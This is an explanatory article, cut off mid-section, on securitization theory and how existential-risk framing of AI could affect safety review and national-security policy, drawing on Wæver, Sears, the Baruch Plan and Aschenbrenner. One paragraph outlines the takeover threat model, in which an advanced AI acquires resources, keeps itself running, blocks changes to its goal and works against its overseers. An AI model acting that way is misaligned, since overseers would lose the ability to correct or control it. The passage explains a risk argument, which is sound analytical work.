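# Securitization theory and the framing of AI as an existential threat

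## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory is a body of work in international relations about how a problem comes to be treated as a security matter, and what governments can then do about it that they could not do before. It is relevant to AI because people who warn that AI threatens human survival generally want more safety review of AI models, yet governments commonly cite threats to survival as a reason to set procedures aside.

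The theory leaves open whether any particular danger is real. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* classes the theory as constructivist, meaning that it deals with how people come to share a belief that something endangers them, and with what follows once they hold that belief. Calling a warning about AI "securitizing" therefore describes its political function, and the warning may still be correct.

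### Where the theory came from

During the Cold War, most security scholars studied armies and the threats states posed to one another. By the 1980s, many wanted to widen the field to include poverty, migration and pollution. Barry Buzan's *People, States and Fear* (1983; second edition 1991) gave these "wideners" a framework. Buzan traced insecurity through five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental.

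Ole Wæver, Buzan's colleague at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, saw merit in the sectors but worried about where the widening would stop. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he warned that adding one protected thing after another had the effect of "expanding the security realm endlessly". He criticized, for example, a proposal by the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg to define security by four human needs (survival, development, freedom and identity). Nearly anything can frustrate somebody's needs, so under this definition nearly anything is a potential security problem, and the word no longer distinguishes security problems from other problems. Wæver also worried about the practical effects of calling something a security issue. States have long used the word "security" about enemies, so a campaigner who applies it to pollution or immigration invites the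 state to take charge and look for someone to defend against.

Wæver thought that wideners and traditionalists both assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He rejected both assumptions. If officials turn something into a security problem by treating it as one, they have made a choice, and other people can ask whether they chose well.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde combined Buzan's sectors with Wæver's account of language in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which became the standard statement of the theory. It allowed security studies to cover any subject, provided someone had handled that subject in a particular way. The approach, which scholars call the Copenhagen School, took some years to catch on. In *Concepts of politics in securitization studies*, Gad and Petersen (2011) counted 83 articles on securitization in international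 relations journals between 1996 and 2009, 64 of them from the last four years of that period. According to Baele and Thomson, the approach never really caught on in the United States.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The process starts with a *securitizing actor*, the person or body that claims there is a threat. This is usually a president or minister, though the 1998 book also allows for bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The actor identifies a *referent object*, the thing it says is under threat and has a right to survive. This is often the state, but it can also be a nation's identity, an industry or a species. The actor then says that some development is an existential threat, meaning that the referent object will not survive, or will not survive as the thing it is, unless somebody acts soon.

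The next step is a demand for *extraordinary measures*. These measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or the use of force, fall outside the rules and procedures that normally bind political actors. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes the 1998 book's description of securitization as taking politics "beyond the established rules of the game".

All of this so far is only an attempt, which the authors call a *securitizing move*. It needs an *audience*, the people whose acceptance the actor has to win. Depending on the case the audience might be voters, a parliament, a cabinet or a circle of generals. If they accept that the threat is existential and that it justifies the measures, the issue has undergone *securitization*. If they shrug, the move has failed. (Scholars argue about how much acceptance is enough, and about how an outsider could observe it.)

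Wæver argues that a claim about survival has this power, while a claim about cost or fairness does not, because survival comes before everything else on the agenda. A state that ceases to exist as a sovereign state can no longer balance a budget or run schools, so a danger of that kind would "alter the premises for all other questions". He borrows the logic from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Going to war is a political decision, but a government at war has to fight by the logic of victory and set aside its ordinary trade-offs. Wæver also quotes Hobbes, who held that whoever has the right to an end, here peace and defense, also has the right to the means and is the judge of both the danger and the remedy. This last point worried Wæver a good deal, because the officials who name the threat also decide what it permits, and he saw no easy way to stop them from using that position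 for their own purposes.

The comparison with promising comes from the philosophy of language. In his 1955 lectures, published as *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to perform an action rather than to describe something, as when they say "I do" at a wedding or name a ship. Philosophers call such an utterance a *speech act*. Austin distinguished the words themselves from what the speaker does in saying them (warning, promising, betting) and from their effects on listeners, such as fright or reassurance.

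A promise to repay a loan on Friday creates an obligation rather than reporting one that already existed. Wæver thinks the word "security" works the same way when a state official uses it. An official who calls a protest movement a security issue moves it into a different category and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop it, even though the statement may sound like a report of fact. The official also in effect commits to stopping the movement, and loses authority if it goes ahead anyway.

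A security speech act can also fail, and Wæver's main example is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the communist governments had treated dissent as a threat to the survival of the system, and that claim, backed by tanks, let them block almost any unwanted change. When the final crisis came, nobody in the ruling elites wanted to make the call to order, and the regimes collapsed from the center.

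### Degrees of politics, and the way back

The 1998 book places every public issue on a scale. An issue is *non-politicized* when the state does not deal with it and hardly anyone debates it. It is *politicized* when it has become part of public policy, so that a government has to make decisions about it and spend money on it. Politicized issues are handled through *normal politics*, the open bargaining, legislation and regulation in which people weigh an issue against other things they want. An issue is *securitized* when an audience has accepted that it is too urgent to be weighed in this way. Any issue can move in either direction over time, whatever its subject.

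Most securitizing moves probably go nowhere, since anyone can say that something threatens survival. The authors list three conditions that help, which Stritzel (2007) discusses in a critique of the theory:

- The speaker follows the expected form, with an existential threat, something worth saving and an emergency measure that offers a way out.
- The speaker has authority with the audience. A defense minister will usually get further than a blogger with the same sentence.
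- The alleged threat has features that make the claim easier to believe. Tanks massing at a border do some of the speaker's work.

None of these guarantees success. The third is something of a concession, because it brings facts about the danger back into a theory that is mostly about talk.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally hope that such moves fail. When one succeeds, they prefer *desecuritization*, which they define as shifting issues "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining processes" of politics. An article on E-International Relations reports their view that security is a kind of failure, which people resort to when they could not handle a problem in the normal way. Part of the reason is a concern for democracy. Baele and Thomson explain that once survival is at stake, there is less room to contest what the government does, and people in power can bypass procedures that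 would otherwise slow them down.

Wæver also argues that emergency tools are often the wrong tools, and his discussion of the environment is more persuasive than his general remarks. By 1995 politicians and activists had begun to speak of "environmental security", and he could see why, because the label gets attention and signals priority. But most environmental damage is a by-product of things people do for other reasons. Powerful central agencies that think in military terms are poorly suited to dealing with it, and looking for a threat from abroad distracts a country from its own emissions. Buzan suggested that making producers and consumers count environmental costs might achieve more in the long run than giving the state emergency powers.

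Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!", and he found a model for it in the détente of the 1970s. Western governments tried to reassure the regimes in the East, reasoning that a regime with fewer threats to point to would have fewer excuses for repression. The general preference for desecuritization has critics. Critical Legal Thinking notes that some of them consider the climate crisis so dire that governments ought to treat it as an emergency.

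### A power plant and a missile

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay by the forum user GideonF against treating advanced AI as a matter of national security, gives an example that shows how the parts of the theory work together. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the smoke kills ten of B's citizens every year. Nobody would expect B to bomb the plant. Then suppose A fires a missile into B and kills five people. Bombing the launch site is now a realistic option, even though the missile killed half as many people as the plant kills every year.

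After the missile, B's president has an easy speech to write. The referent object is the state and its sovereignty, and the public already sees missile attacks as a danger to states. The president commands the armed forces and can order a strike that night without waiting for a court or a long parliamentary debate. Most of the audience will accept what the president says.

If the same president gave the same speech about the smoke, it would sound unhinged and the move would fail. B would instead complain, negotiate emission limits, and perhaps offer to pay for filters, all of which is normal politics. In the years before anyone had traced the deaths to the plant, they were not a political issue at all.

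B arguably has good reason to treat the missile differently from the plant. A missile is evidence of hostile intent and more may follow, whereas the plant's harm is steady and unintended. Buzan himself noted that environmental threats are mostly unintentional, and Wæver agreed that this puts them outside the contest of wills that security has traditionally been about. GideonF also grants that the material facts affect how easily a speaker can securitize something. So the example shows only that the number of deaths will not predict which problem gets emergency treatment, because somebody has to say what the deaths mean and somebody else has to agree. It does not show that the choice of emergencies is arbitrary.

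Actual pollution has been received much like the imaginary plant. Hough's *Ecological Security* describes the argument that pollution merits emergency treatment simply because it kills millions of people. Traditionalists resist this argument because they do not think non-military problems qualify, and most ecologists resist it because they fear a military response.

### Existential risk from AI and safety review

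*Existential risk from AI* is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A common argument for taking it seriously is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well in pursuit of a goal would have reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and prevent people from changing its goal. If people would not endorse that goal and the system plans better than they do, they may be unable to correct it. Such a system could work against the people trying to contain it, unlike a hazard such as nuclear contamination.

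Some people who worry about existential risk from AI picture something slower than a sudden takeover. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risks, and Jan Kulveit and colleagues wrote of "gradual disempowerment" through incremental AI development. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, cites both papers. The difference matters for securitization because a speaker warning of a slow loss of control can't point to a discrete threat such as a missile.

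*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats narratives of existential AI risk as securitizing moves, which mobilize political attention and regulatory resources. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, add the standard caution that a successful move proves only that the portrayal was persuasive. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, observes that many existential risk researchers instead treat the risks as hard facts and security as a good that people can in principle attain. Wæver set out to overturn nearly the same two assumptions. The two fields can easily talk past each other, because existential risk researchers ask how likely a catastrophe is, while securitization theorists ask what actions people legitimize by announcing it.

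People who give these warnings usually request fairly undramatic measures. *Safety review* means any test, evaluation or approval that an AI model must undergo before its developer releases it or anyone uses it. Evaluators might test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its overseers. Advocates often want outsiders to check the developer's results, and some want a regulator with the power to withhold approval.

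On the Copenhagen School's scale, nearly all of this is normal politics. A testing requirement has a cost, a deadline and an office to administer it, and legislators can weigh it against speed or price as they would any other rule. Only the argument for it is framed in terms of survival. Like many other rules, it may also allow a *waiver*, an official decision that lets a developer skip a required safety review, or proceed without passing it, in a given case.

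## How to tell whether an issue has been securitized

An official who cites a grave threat when granting a waiver may be securitizing an issue, or may be making an ordinary policy change and describing it in dramatic language. Scholars disagree about how to tell the difference. Some ask whether an audience accepted the claim about the threat. Others require evidence that someone broke or suspended a rule. The Paris School, a group of researchers associated with Didier Bigo, looks at routine work such as databases, budgets and border checks, which can make something a security matter without anyone declaring an emergency. These tests sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same events.

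### Did an audience accept the threat?

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde made audience acceptance the test in their 1998 book, but they made it fairly easy to meet. The claim only has to resonate enough with the audience that the actor could then justify an emergency measure, even if nobody adopts one. Acceptance doesn't have to come from a free and fair debate, since they thought that any political order rests partly on coercion.

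It is hard to say how anyone would observe this resonance. Bright (2012), in *Securitization, Terror and Control*, cites a complaint by Mark Salter, who studied failed counter-terrorism programs, that from the outside a claim people reject looks the same as one they accept but that leads to no policy. Opinion surveys help only a little. They can show how the public reacts to warnings that AI could cause human extinction, but people who believe a warning may not agree to suspend a rule because of it.

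Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's main revisers, criticizes its reliance on Austin's account of speech acts. Saying "I do" at a wedding takes effect whatever the guests think of the match, but a prime minister who needs parliament's consent has to negotiate for it, because a declaration alone is not enough. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, takes up this point and concludes that the Copenhagen School will have to give less weight to either the power of the words or the role of the audience.

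Balzacq's other complaint is about context. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka contrast an "internalist" view, in which a security speech reshapes its own setting, with an "externalist" view, in which the setting independently affects what people will believe and which speakers get a hearing. For example, a warning about terrorism meant something different to Americans in 2000 than in 2002.

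Wæver replies that speech can create meaning and authority that were not there before, so an analyst who explains everything by context will miss the occasions when a speaker changes what is possible. This seems right about some speeches, but probably not most. Wæver has also acknowledged that an argument can be powerful in one period and sound absurd in another, which concedes much of the externalists' argument.

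Stritzel adds that speakers start from very unequal positions. For example, organized crime came to be seen as a major threat to the United States between the early 1950s and the late 1960s. The main securitizing actor was the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, which for a long time worked in the background and used its superior control over the flow of information. An audience that learns about a threat mainly from the agency promoting it can do little to check that agency. Stritzel also asks what acceptance could mean when the speaker is a dictator.

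### When audiences disagree

Most claims about security reach several audiences at once. In *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, Roe (2008) studied Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq and distinguished two kinds of support. The public can give *moral* support by agreeing that something is a security problem. Parliament gives *formal* support by agreeing to extraordinary measures to deal with it. Tony Blair, then prime minister, won the vote in Parliament without winning over the public, and the invasion went ahead.

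Roe concludes that formal support is the more important kind. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka similarly advise scholars to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act. This advice is useful, but it doesn't explain how a threat can come to dominate a country's politics when much of the public has not accepted it.

Audiences may also accept different parts of the same claim. Voters might agree that a danger is real, while legislators agree that it justifies one new power and officials agree only to change how they process applications. Allies may decline to treat it as an emergency. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024), a conference paper, describes how the Bush administration sought international support for invading Iraq. Britain securitized Iraq to take part in the war, and Germany did not.

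Evidence that an audience believes in a threat does not by itself show that it has accepted any particular measure against it. Bright points out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, few people in Western countries disputed that terrorism was a security threat, yet their governments won acceptance for only some of the many counter-terrorism policies they proposed.

### Did anyone break a rule?

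The second test is easier to apply, because a suspended rule usually leaves a record. It also comes from the 1998 book, but Floyd (2016) points out in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures* that the book is inconsistent about it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde define securitization in one passage by existential threats, emergency action and "breaking free of rules", and in another they say that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure. Floyd reconciles the passages by saying that an issue becomes securitized when the audience accepts the threat, and that the securitization "succeeds" when somebody carries out extraordinary measures. In practice, many researchers look only for the measures.

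A further question is which rule gives way. Bright's example is the control order, which Britain used against terrorism suspects. After September 11, the British government detained some foreign suspects without charge, a policy that turned out to breach the country's human rights obligations. Control orders replaced that policy and let the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, regulate a suspect's life in great detail without locking the suspect up. In September 2007, the authorities refused one person permission to study for a biology qualification because the course might have taught skills useful for an attack. Yet seven of the 45 people placed under these orders since 2005 had absconded.

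The policy controlled what suspects studied but let them run away, a combination nobody would have designed by considering the threat alone. Bright argues that the government had to negotiate with two audiences, and that all three weighed the rules against one another as well as against security. The rule with the weakest support gave way, which Bright calls the "breaking point". If this is right, a speaker who persuades people of a threat has only limited control over which protections they lose.

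### Does "extraordinary" mean illegal?

Michael Williams traces the theory's idea of emergency to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who argued that the sovereign decides both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. On this reading, a securitizing actor is most effective when it can legitimately act outside rules that would otherwise bind it.

Floyd objects that governments in liberal democracies rarely behave like this and generally stay within the law. Their extraordinary measures take other forms. The legislature passes new laws to deal with the threat or grants emergency powers, or the government uses existing security agencies or emergency legislation on a problem they have not handled before. Paul Roe argues that even the speed of lawmaking can be extraordinary, as when a government fast-tracks a bill.

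A measure can be extraordinary without being illegal, provided that it departs from a constraint that normally binds the people involved. That constraint may be political. Bright notes that sending troops abroad may be lawful but politically impossible until the public or the legislature sees a threat. Some legal rules also contain security exceptions, which an official can invoke more or less on their own authority. A waiver clause in a safety review requirement can work this way. An official who uses it breaks no law but sets aside a procedure that would otherwise have applied.

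That is a loose standard, and Williams has asked whether minor regulatory changes should count just because officials describe them in the language of security. The *Symposium introduction* on when securitization is morally permissible suggests a possible stricter standard. It argues that the moral question matters most when most reasonable people would ordinarily find the measures unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved, though it does not limit the term to such measures. If researchers used that threshold for "extraordinary", skipping a test would probably count only if it exposed people to serious harm.

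### Security without an emergency

Both tests so far assume that an issue becomes a security matter at a particular moment. Bigo thinks this misses most of what happens. In his account, police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts make something a security issue by bringing it into their daily work of profiling populations, assessing risks and sharing data. In Europe, the same professionals came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking, and treated them as connected problems. This crowded out other ways of seeing them, for example as questions of social inequality.

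Balzacq found something similar in the European Union's systems for exchanging security information. As officials linked more databases, people whose jobs had not been about security began to work as security professionals. Tugba Basaran, who studies law as a security tool, points to airport waiting zones, which look like an exceptional measure but were often created through ordinary laws. A researcher who looked only for a dramatic speech or a suspended constitution would miss both cases.

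McDonald agrees that the search for a decisive moment is too narrow. Even the Iraq case has at least three candidates: Blair's public statements about Saddam Hussein's weapons, the vote in Parliament, and the invasion itself. McDonald also thinks the framework concentrates too narrowly on the speech of powerful people, which leaves out images, physical practices and people who cannot safely speak. Lene Hansen had already criticized the neglect of people who cannot safely speak, using the example of honor killings in Pakistan, a danger that victims may not be able to name. McDonald's other criticism is that the framework treats security only as naming threats, although people also argue about security by saying what they value and want to protect.

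Wæver replies to such critics that a theory is allowed to have limits. He also asks how scholars would recognize security if they dropped its exceptional form, which is a serious difficulty for the routine-practice test. Most scholars of European migration say that the EU has securitized it, and many point to administrative practice. Christina Boswell disagrees, noting that few people in European public debate tried to link migration with terrorism after September 11. Where policy did link the two, she adds, governments mostly used migration controls to catch terrorists, rather than counter-terrorism tools to control migrants. Andrew Neal likewise argues that the EU's border agency, Frontex, grew out of a risk-based approach, not a successful securitizing move. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka attribute the disagreement to differences in how much weight scholars give to talk and to practice.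 The routine-practice test is probably best for noticing slow change, and weaker at establishing that a claim about survival caused it.

### Is an audience needed at all?

Floyd goes further than the other critics and drops the requirement of audience acceptance. In Floyd's version, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, and that person or someone under their instruction then changes their behavior, even in an entirely ordinary way, and justifies the change by referring to the threat.

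According to this argument, a securitizing move is either a warning to an aggressor or a promise to protect a referent object, so the aggressor and the referent object are its only real audiences. Their acceptance doesn't reliably predict what happens next. An aggressor who accepts the warning and backs down removes the reason to act, which prevents securitization. And people who reject an offer of protection may get it anyway. In a later article, *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, Floyd gives the example of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014 and 2015, when many people in the affected areas strongly opposed the emergency response meant to save them.

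Floyd also distinguishes a securitizing move from a securitizing request. A move comes from someone who can act on the threat or order others to, while a pressure group that wants the government to act is only making a request. By this standard, most scientists and campaigners who warn about AI are making requests, though in the Copenhagen School's broader usage they can be securitizing actors.

One objection is that without acceptance or broken rules, securitization is hard to tell apart from ordinary policymaking. Floyd replies that this is a problem only for scholars who think they understand security better than the people who practice it. That reply is consistent, but a government that cited a threat to justify adding a safety test would meet Floyd's criteria as easily as one that cited the same threat to justify waiving it. Anyone who wants to know whether alarm weakens safety review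 must therefore also track how the rules change.

Floyd's demand for a stated justification is still worth keeping because it links the measure to the claim of a threat. Salter had proposed looking for new policies or powers, and Floyd objected that a government might have introduced those policies anyway. A stated justification does not fully solve this problem because, as Floyd acknowledges, officials can cite a threat insincerely.

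### Four questions for any case

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any suspected securitization:

1. Who claimed that what was threatening whom?
2. Who accepted the claim, and which part of it did they accept?
3. Which rule did somebody set aside?
4. Would they have set it aside anyway?

The fourth question is usually the hardest to answer. Useful evidence includes plans that existed before anyone made the claim, and similar governments that faced the same claim but acted differently. Britain and Germany offer a rough comparison. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* attributes their different paths over Iraq to the individual choices of Blair and Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, which suggests that Britain's part in the war was not inevitable. The countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

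McDonald's account of the *Tampa* is relevant to all four questions. In August 2001 this cargo ship rescued more than 400 asylum-seekers trying to reach Australia by boat, and the Australian government used its navy to block the ship.

Leaders at the highest levels of government described asylum-seekers as an immediate threat to Australia's security. McDonald sees signs of audience consent within weeks, though he doesn't separate voters from legislators. The government set aside parts of international refugee law and deployed the military against a ship carrying people who had just been rescued.

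Australia had been treating asylum-seekers as a security problem since at least the mid-1990s. The nationalist politician Pauline Hanson had campaigned against immigration, and the government already held asylum-seekers in detention centers. Some harsh response was therefore likely whatever ministers said in August 2001. But sending the navy to stop people arriving is different from detaining them after they arrive, and nothing in the earlier record made a blockade inevitable. The claims made in 2001 probably help to explain the blockade, and the previous years help to explain why people were ready to accept those claims.

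## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Governments that announce a threat usually say they are protecting their own country, as the Australian government did. People who warn about existential risk from AI speak of protecting humanity instead. But humanity has no government, army or treasury, so anyone who wants to act on the warning has to go through states, whose officials will ask what the danger means for their own country.

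The referent object is the state in *national securitization* and a civilization or all of humanity in *macrosecuritization*. Both can begin with the same technology and lead to opposite policies. A government has a reason to slow down together with its rivals if it thinks AI endangers everyone, but to build its own AI first if it thinks a rival's AI endangers the nation.

### Why states are easier to defend

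Buzan and Wæver introduced the larger scale in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), partly to fill a gap in their own theory. The Copenhagen School had mostly studied what they call the middle level of world politics, between individuals and the international system as a whole, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. They had expected most securitization to happen at this level, because states can easily portray each other as threats and it is harder to find an audience for claims about a single person or the whole world.

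It is not hard to see why. A state has citizens who already think of themselves as "we", leaders with the authority to speak for them, and neighbors who can play the enemy. Nobody holds an office that entitles them to speak for humanity, and there are no outsiders to defend it against. A scientist who announces that the species is in danger is addressing everyone, which means that no one in particular has to answer. (Hobson and the co-author Olaf Corry have a separate worry, that people who claim to speak for humanity may be speaking for the powerful.)

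People can also believe such a claim and still not demand action. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how the world came to depend on nuclear weapons. A forum summary of the article, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, describes surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them. Most of them still did not list it among their country's biggest problems. They seem to have regarded it as a problem for the distant future, and one they could do nothing about.

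Even so, Buzan and Wæver came to think that more securitization happens above the middle level than they had allowed. The Cold War is the standard example. Each side claimed to defend a way of life that would be good for everyone, and many smaller conflicts became part of the larger one. A government fighting a local rebellion could call the rebels communists and ask Washington for weapons. Such conflicts were often older than the Cold War, but linking them to it gave them a new meaning and a sponsor. Buzan and Wæver call a set of connected securitizations like this a *security constellation*.

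Claims about a large threat can also restrain rivalries between the countries it endangers. France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years, but after 1945 a shared fear of the Soviet Union gave France and West Germany a strong reason to put that history aside. This offers some hope to people who want a global response to AI. If governments came to fear AI more than they feared each other, the rivalry between the United States and China might become secondary to a common effort.

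The comparison is imperfect because each side in the Cold War had a human enemy, and a danger without one may not have the same effect. Buzan and Wæver distinguish claims about a physical danger to the planet from *inclusive universalism*, their term for a creed, such as liberalism or communism, that its followers think would benefit the whole world. Someone defending such a creed can sincerely claim to be defending humanity while preparing to fight a large part of it.

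### Why great powers fail to act

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, wanted to know why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers that could kill everyone. States normally protect themselves with armies, alliances and deterrence. Sears thought these methods were useless against some of these dangers and helped create others.

Sears's doctoral dissertation calls the problem *macrosecuritization failure*. The term applies only when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue has described it as an existential threat to humanity and offered hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way that is "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

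The dissertation covers ten cases. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, which relies heavily on Sears, four of them were at least partly successful: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter. The other six were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by Belfield (2023), a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, divides the cases in nearly the same way.

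In Sears's explanation, the great powers decide what happens because no world body has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity and act on it. These states are both the main speakers and the main audience. (In an earlier paper, Sears identified the great powers as the states able to destroy humanity, which were the United States, Russia and China.) Extraordinary action becomes possible if they agree that a danger threatens everyone and matters more than their other concerns. Otherwise, the rest of the world can't do much.

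Whether states agree on how to handle a common danger depends on whether their leaders believe that humanity or the nation most needs protection. Protecting humanity calls for mutual restraint, shared control and some limits on sovereignty, while protecting the nation calls for military strength, deterrence and staying ahead. Leaders can see the same technology as a threat to both, but they cannot give both top priority, and the remedies often conflict. Sears found that where states failed to agree, leaders put the nation first because they feared their rivals more than they feared the common danger.

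Sears suggests that three conditions affect the outcome: how stable the distribution of power between states is; which groups inside each country have an interest in promoting one of the stories, and how much influence they have; and what leaders believe about the threat.

### The Baruch Plan

Sears examined in detail the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb warned that an arms race could destroy civilization. Quite a few politicians agreed, and some wanted a world government. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential scientific adviser, published a proposal for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its most dangerous nuclear plants. States would be forbidden to run such plants themselves,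 so the discovery of one would give other states early warning.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a revised version to the United Nations. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) opens a critique of nuclear deterrence with this line. The speech met almost all of the theory's conditions for a successful securitizing move. Baruch represented the most powerful state in the world, the threat was to everyone, and the plan offered a way to avoid it.

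The terms were much more cautious than the speech. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months of the agreement taking effect.

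Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. If Baruch's scheme had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have had bombs and the Soviets would have opened their territory to inspectors. If Gromyko's had collapsed, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no reliable way to know whether the Soviets were building any. Both positions made sense for a state concerned first with its rival. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that summer, which probably made agreement harder.

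In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since the Soviets had a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

The forum summary *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* suggests that rivalry was not the only obstacle to international control of the bomb. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for it, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. The bomb's history also shows what social scientists call the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people cannot agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they do agree, armies, alliances and industries have grown up around it, and removing it has become difficult.

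### The ozone layer

The ozone case began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years, but treaty negotiations went slowly. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

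The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and it restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. At later meetings governments agreed to phase CFCs out altogether, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

The Cold War hardly interfered with the ozone agreement, because no country's defense depended on CFCs. The Soviet Union signed after getting permission to finish some factories that were already in its five-year plan. American officials calculated that preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the cuts would cost. DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. Officials could present ozone loss as a threat to the nation, but protecting the nation required the same policy as protecting humanity.

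This supports Sears's view that great-power agreement is important. It fits less well with the idea that humanity needs extraordinary measures, because the Montreal Protocol looks much like normal politics. Governments bargained over percentages and deadlines, made allowances for difficult cases and met regularly to review the evidence. Scientists gave plenty of warnings, and the ozone hole probably sped up the process, but nobody suspended any rules. Wæver could fairly cite the case as a success for treating an environmental problem as an environmental issue rather than a security threat.

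### Aschenbrenner's essay and the reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is probably the best-known argument for treating advanced AI as a matter of national security. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He predicts that within a few years companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans. He expects superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, to follow soon after.

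Aschenbrenner expects the US government to absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. He also demands in his essay that AI labs be as secure as the B-21 bomber program and that the United States use nuclear deterrence to protect its data centers, as Dubach notes in the retrospective *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

*Against Aschenbrenner* was posted in July 2024 under the usernames GideonF on LessWrong and Deogin on the Effective Altruism Forum. It applies Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay, beginning with a word count. Aschenbrenner uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Only one of his seven uses of "existential" clearly refers to a danger that AGI poses to humanity, while three describe an "existential race" with China. He writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win".

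Word counts are crude evidence, because an essay that recommends a government project will mention the government's concerns often. Aschenbrenner also lists "we must not screw it up" as one of three main principles. But Aschenbrenner is fairly open about the essay's priorities, and reports losing the most sleep over a scenario in which China or another adversary steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an AI that can do AI research. This scenario treats the adversary as the threat and the AI as an asset to protect. GideonF accepts that Aschenbrenner wants to protect the whole "free world" and probably thinks an American victory would be good for everyone. That makes the essay an example of inclusive universalism, which in practice can be very hard to tell apart from nationalism.

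The reply then argues that this framing changes what governments will do. Once officials believe that the nation's survival depends on having the best AI, they see a rival's progress as the danger and their own as the defense. They will race even if the rival is far behind, because they can't risk being wrong. Anything that slows them down will start to look like helping the enemy.

GideonF argues that national securitization would make technical standards and model evaluations seem like a distraction. This would be bad for safety review, though several more steps would be needed before a review was actually waived.

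GideonF also accuses Aschenbrenner of dismissing the alternatives too quickly. The essay says that proposals to pause AI development are "clearly not the way" but offers little argument for this. It also says that AGI may require an enormous and expensive national effort. If so, a country could avoid building it by declining to make that effort, and a pause would cost less than people assume. Aschenbrenner also thinks superintelligence might defeat even nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that believed this would have a motive to attack before the project was finished, and both sides would have a motive to agree that neither should finish it.

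Such an agreement might be easier to reach than the Baruch Plan was. In 1946 the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviets would not give up building one while the Americans kept theirs. Nobody would have to give up a superintelligence now, because none exists yet. GideonF correctly notes that governments drafted and negotiated the Baruch Plan in only about a year, but the negotiations failed, which weakens the point.

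The reply suggests that experts could persuade governments that AI threatens everyone. Scientists helped persuade governments about ozone and nuclear winter, but failed over atomic energy, where many started campaigning only after the Manhattan Project had ended and their influence had faded. AI safety researchers have more money and already hold some government posts. The companies they want to restrain have publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction, so denying it later would be harder for them than denying climate change was for oil companies.

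### Does a national frame always favor speed?

Aschenbrenner answers that moving quickly can improve safety by giving the United States a larger lead. If the country leads by only a month or two, he argues, it will have to rush through the most dangerous period. A lead of a year or two would let it spend an extra six months, say, on making superintelligence safe. He is also fairly optimistic that researchers can solve the technical problem if they have that time, and anyone who shares this view will find the national project much more attractive.

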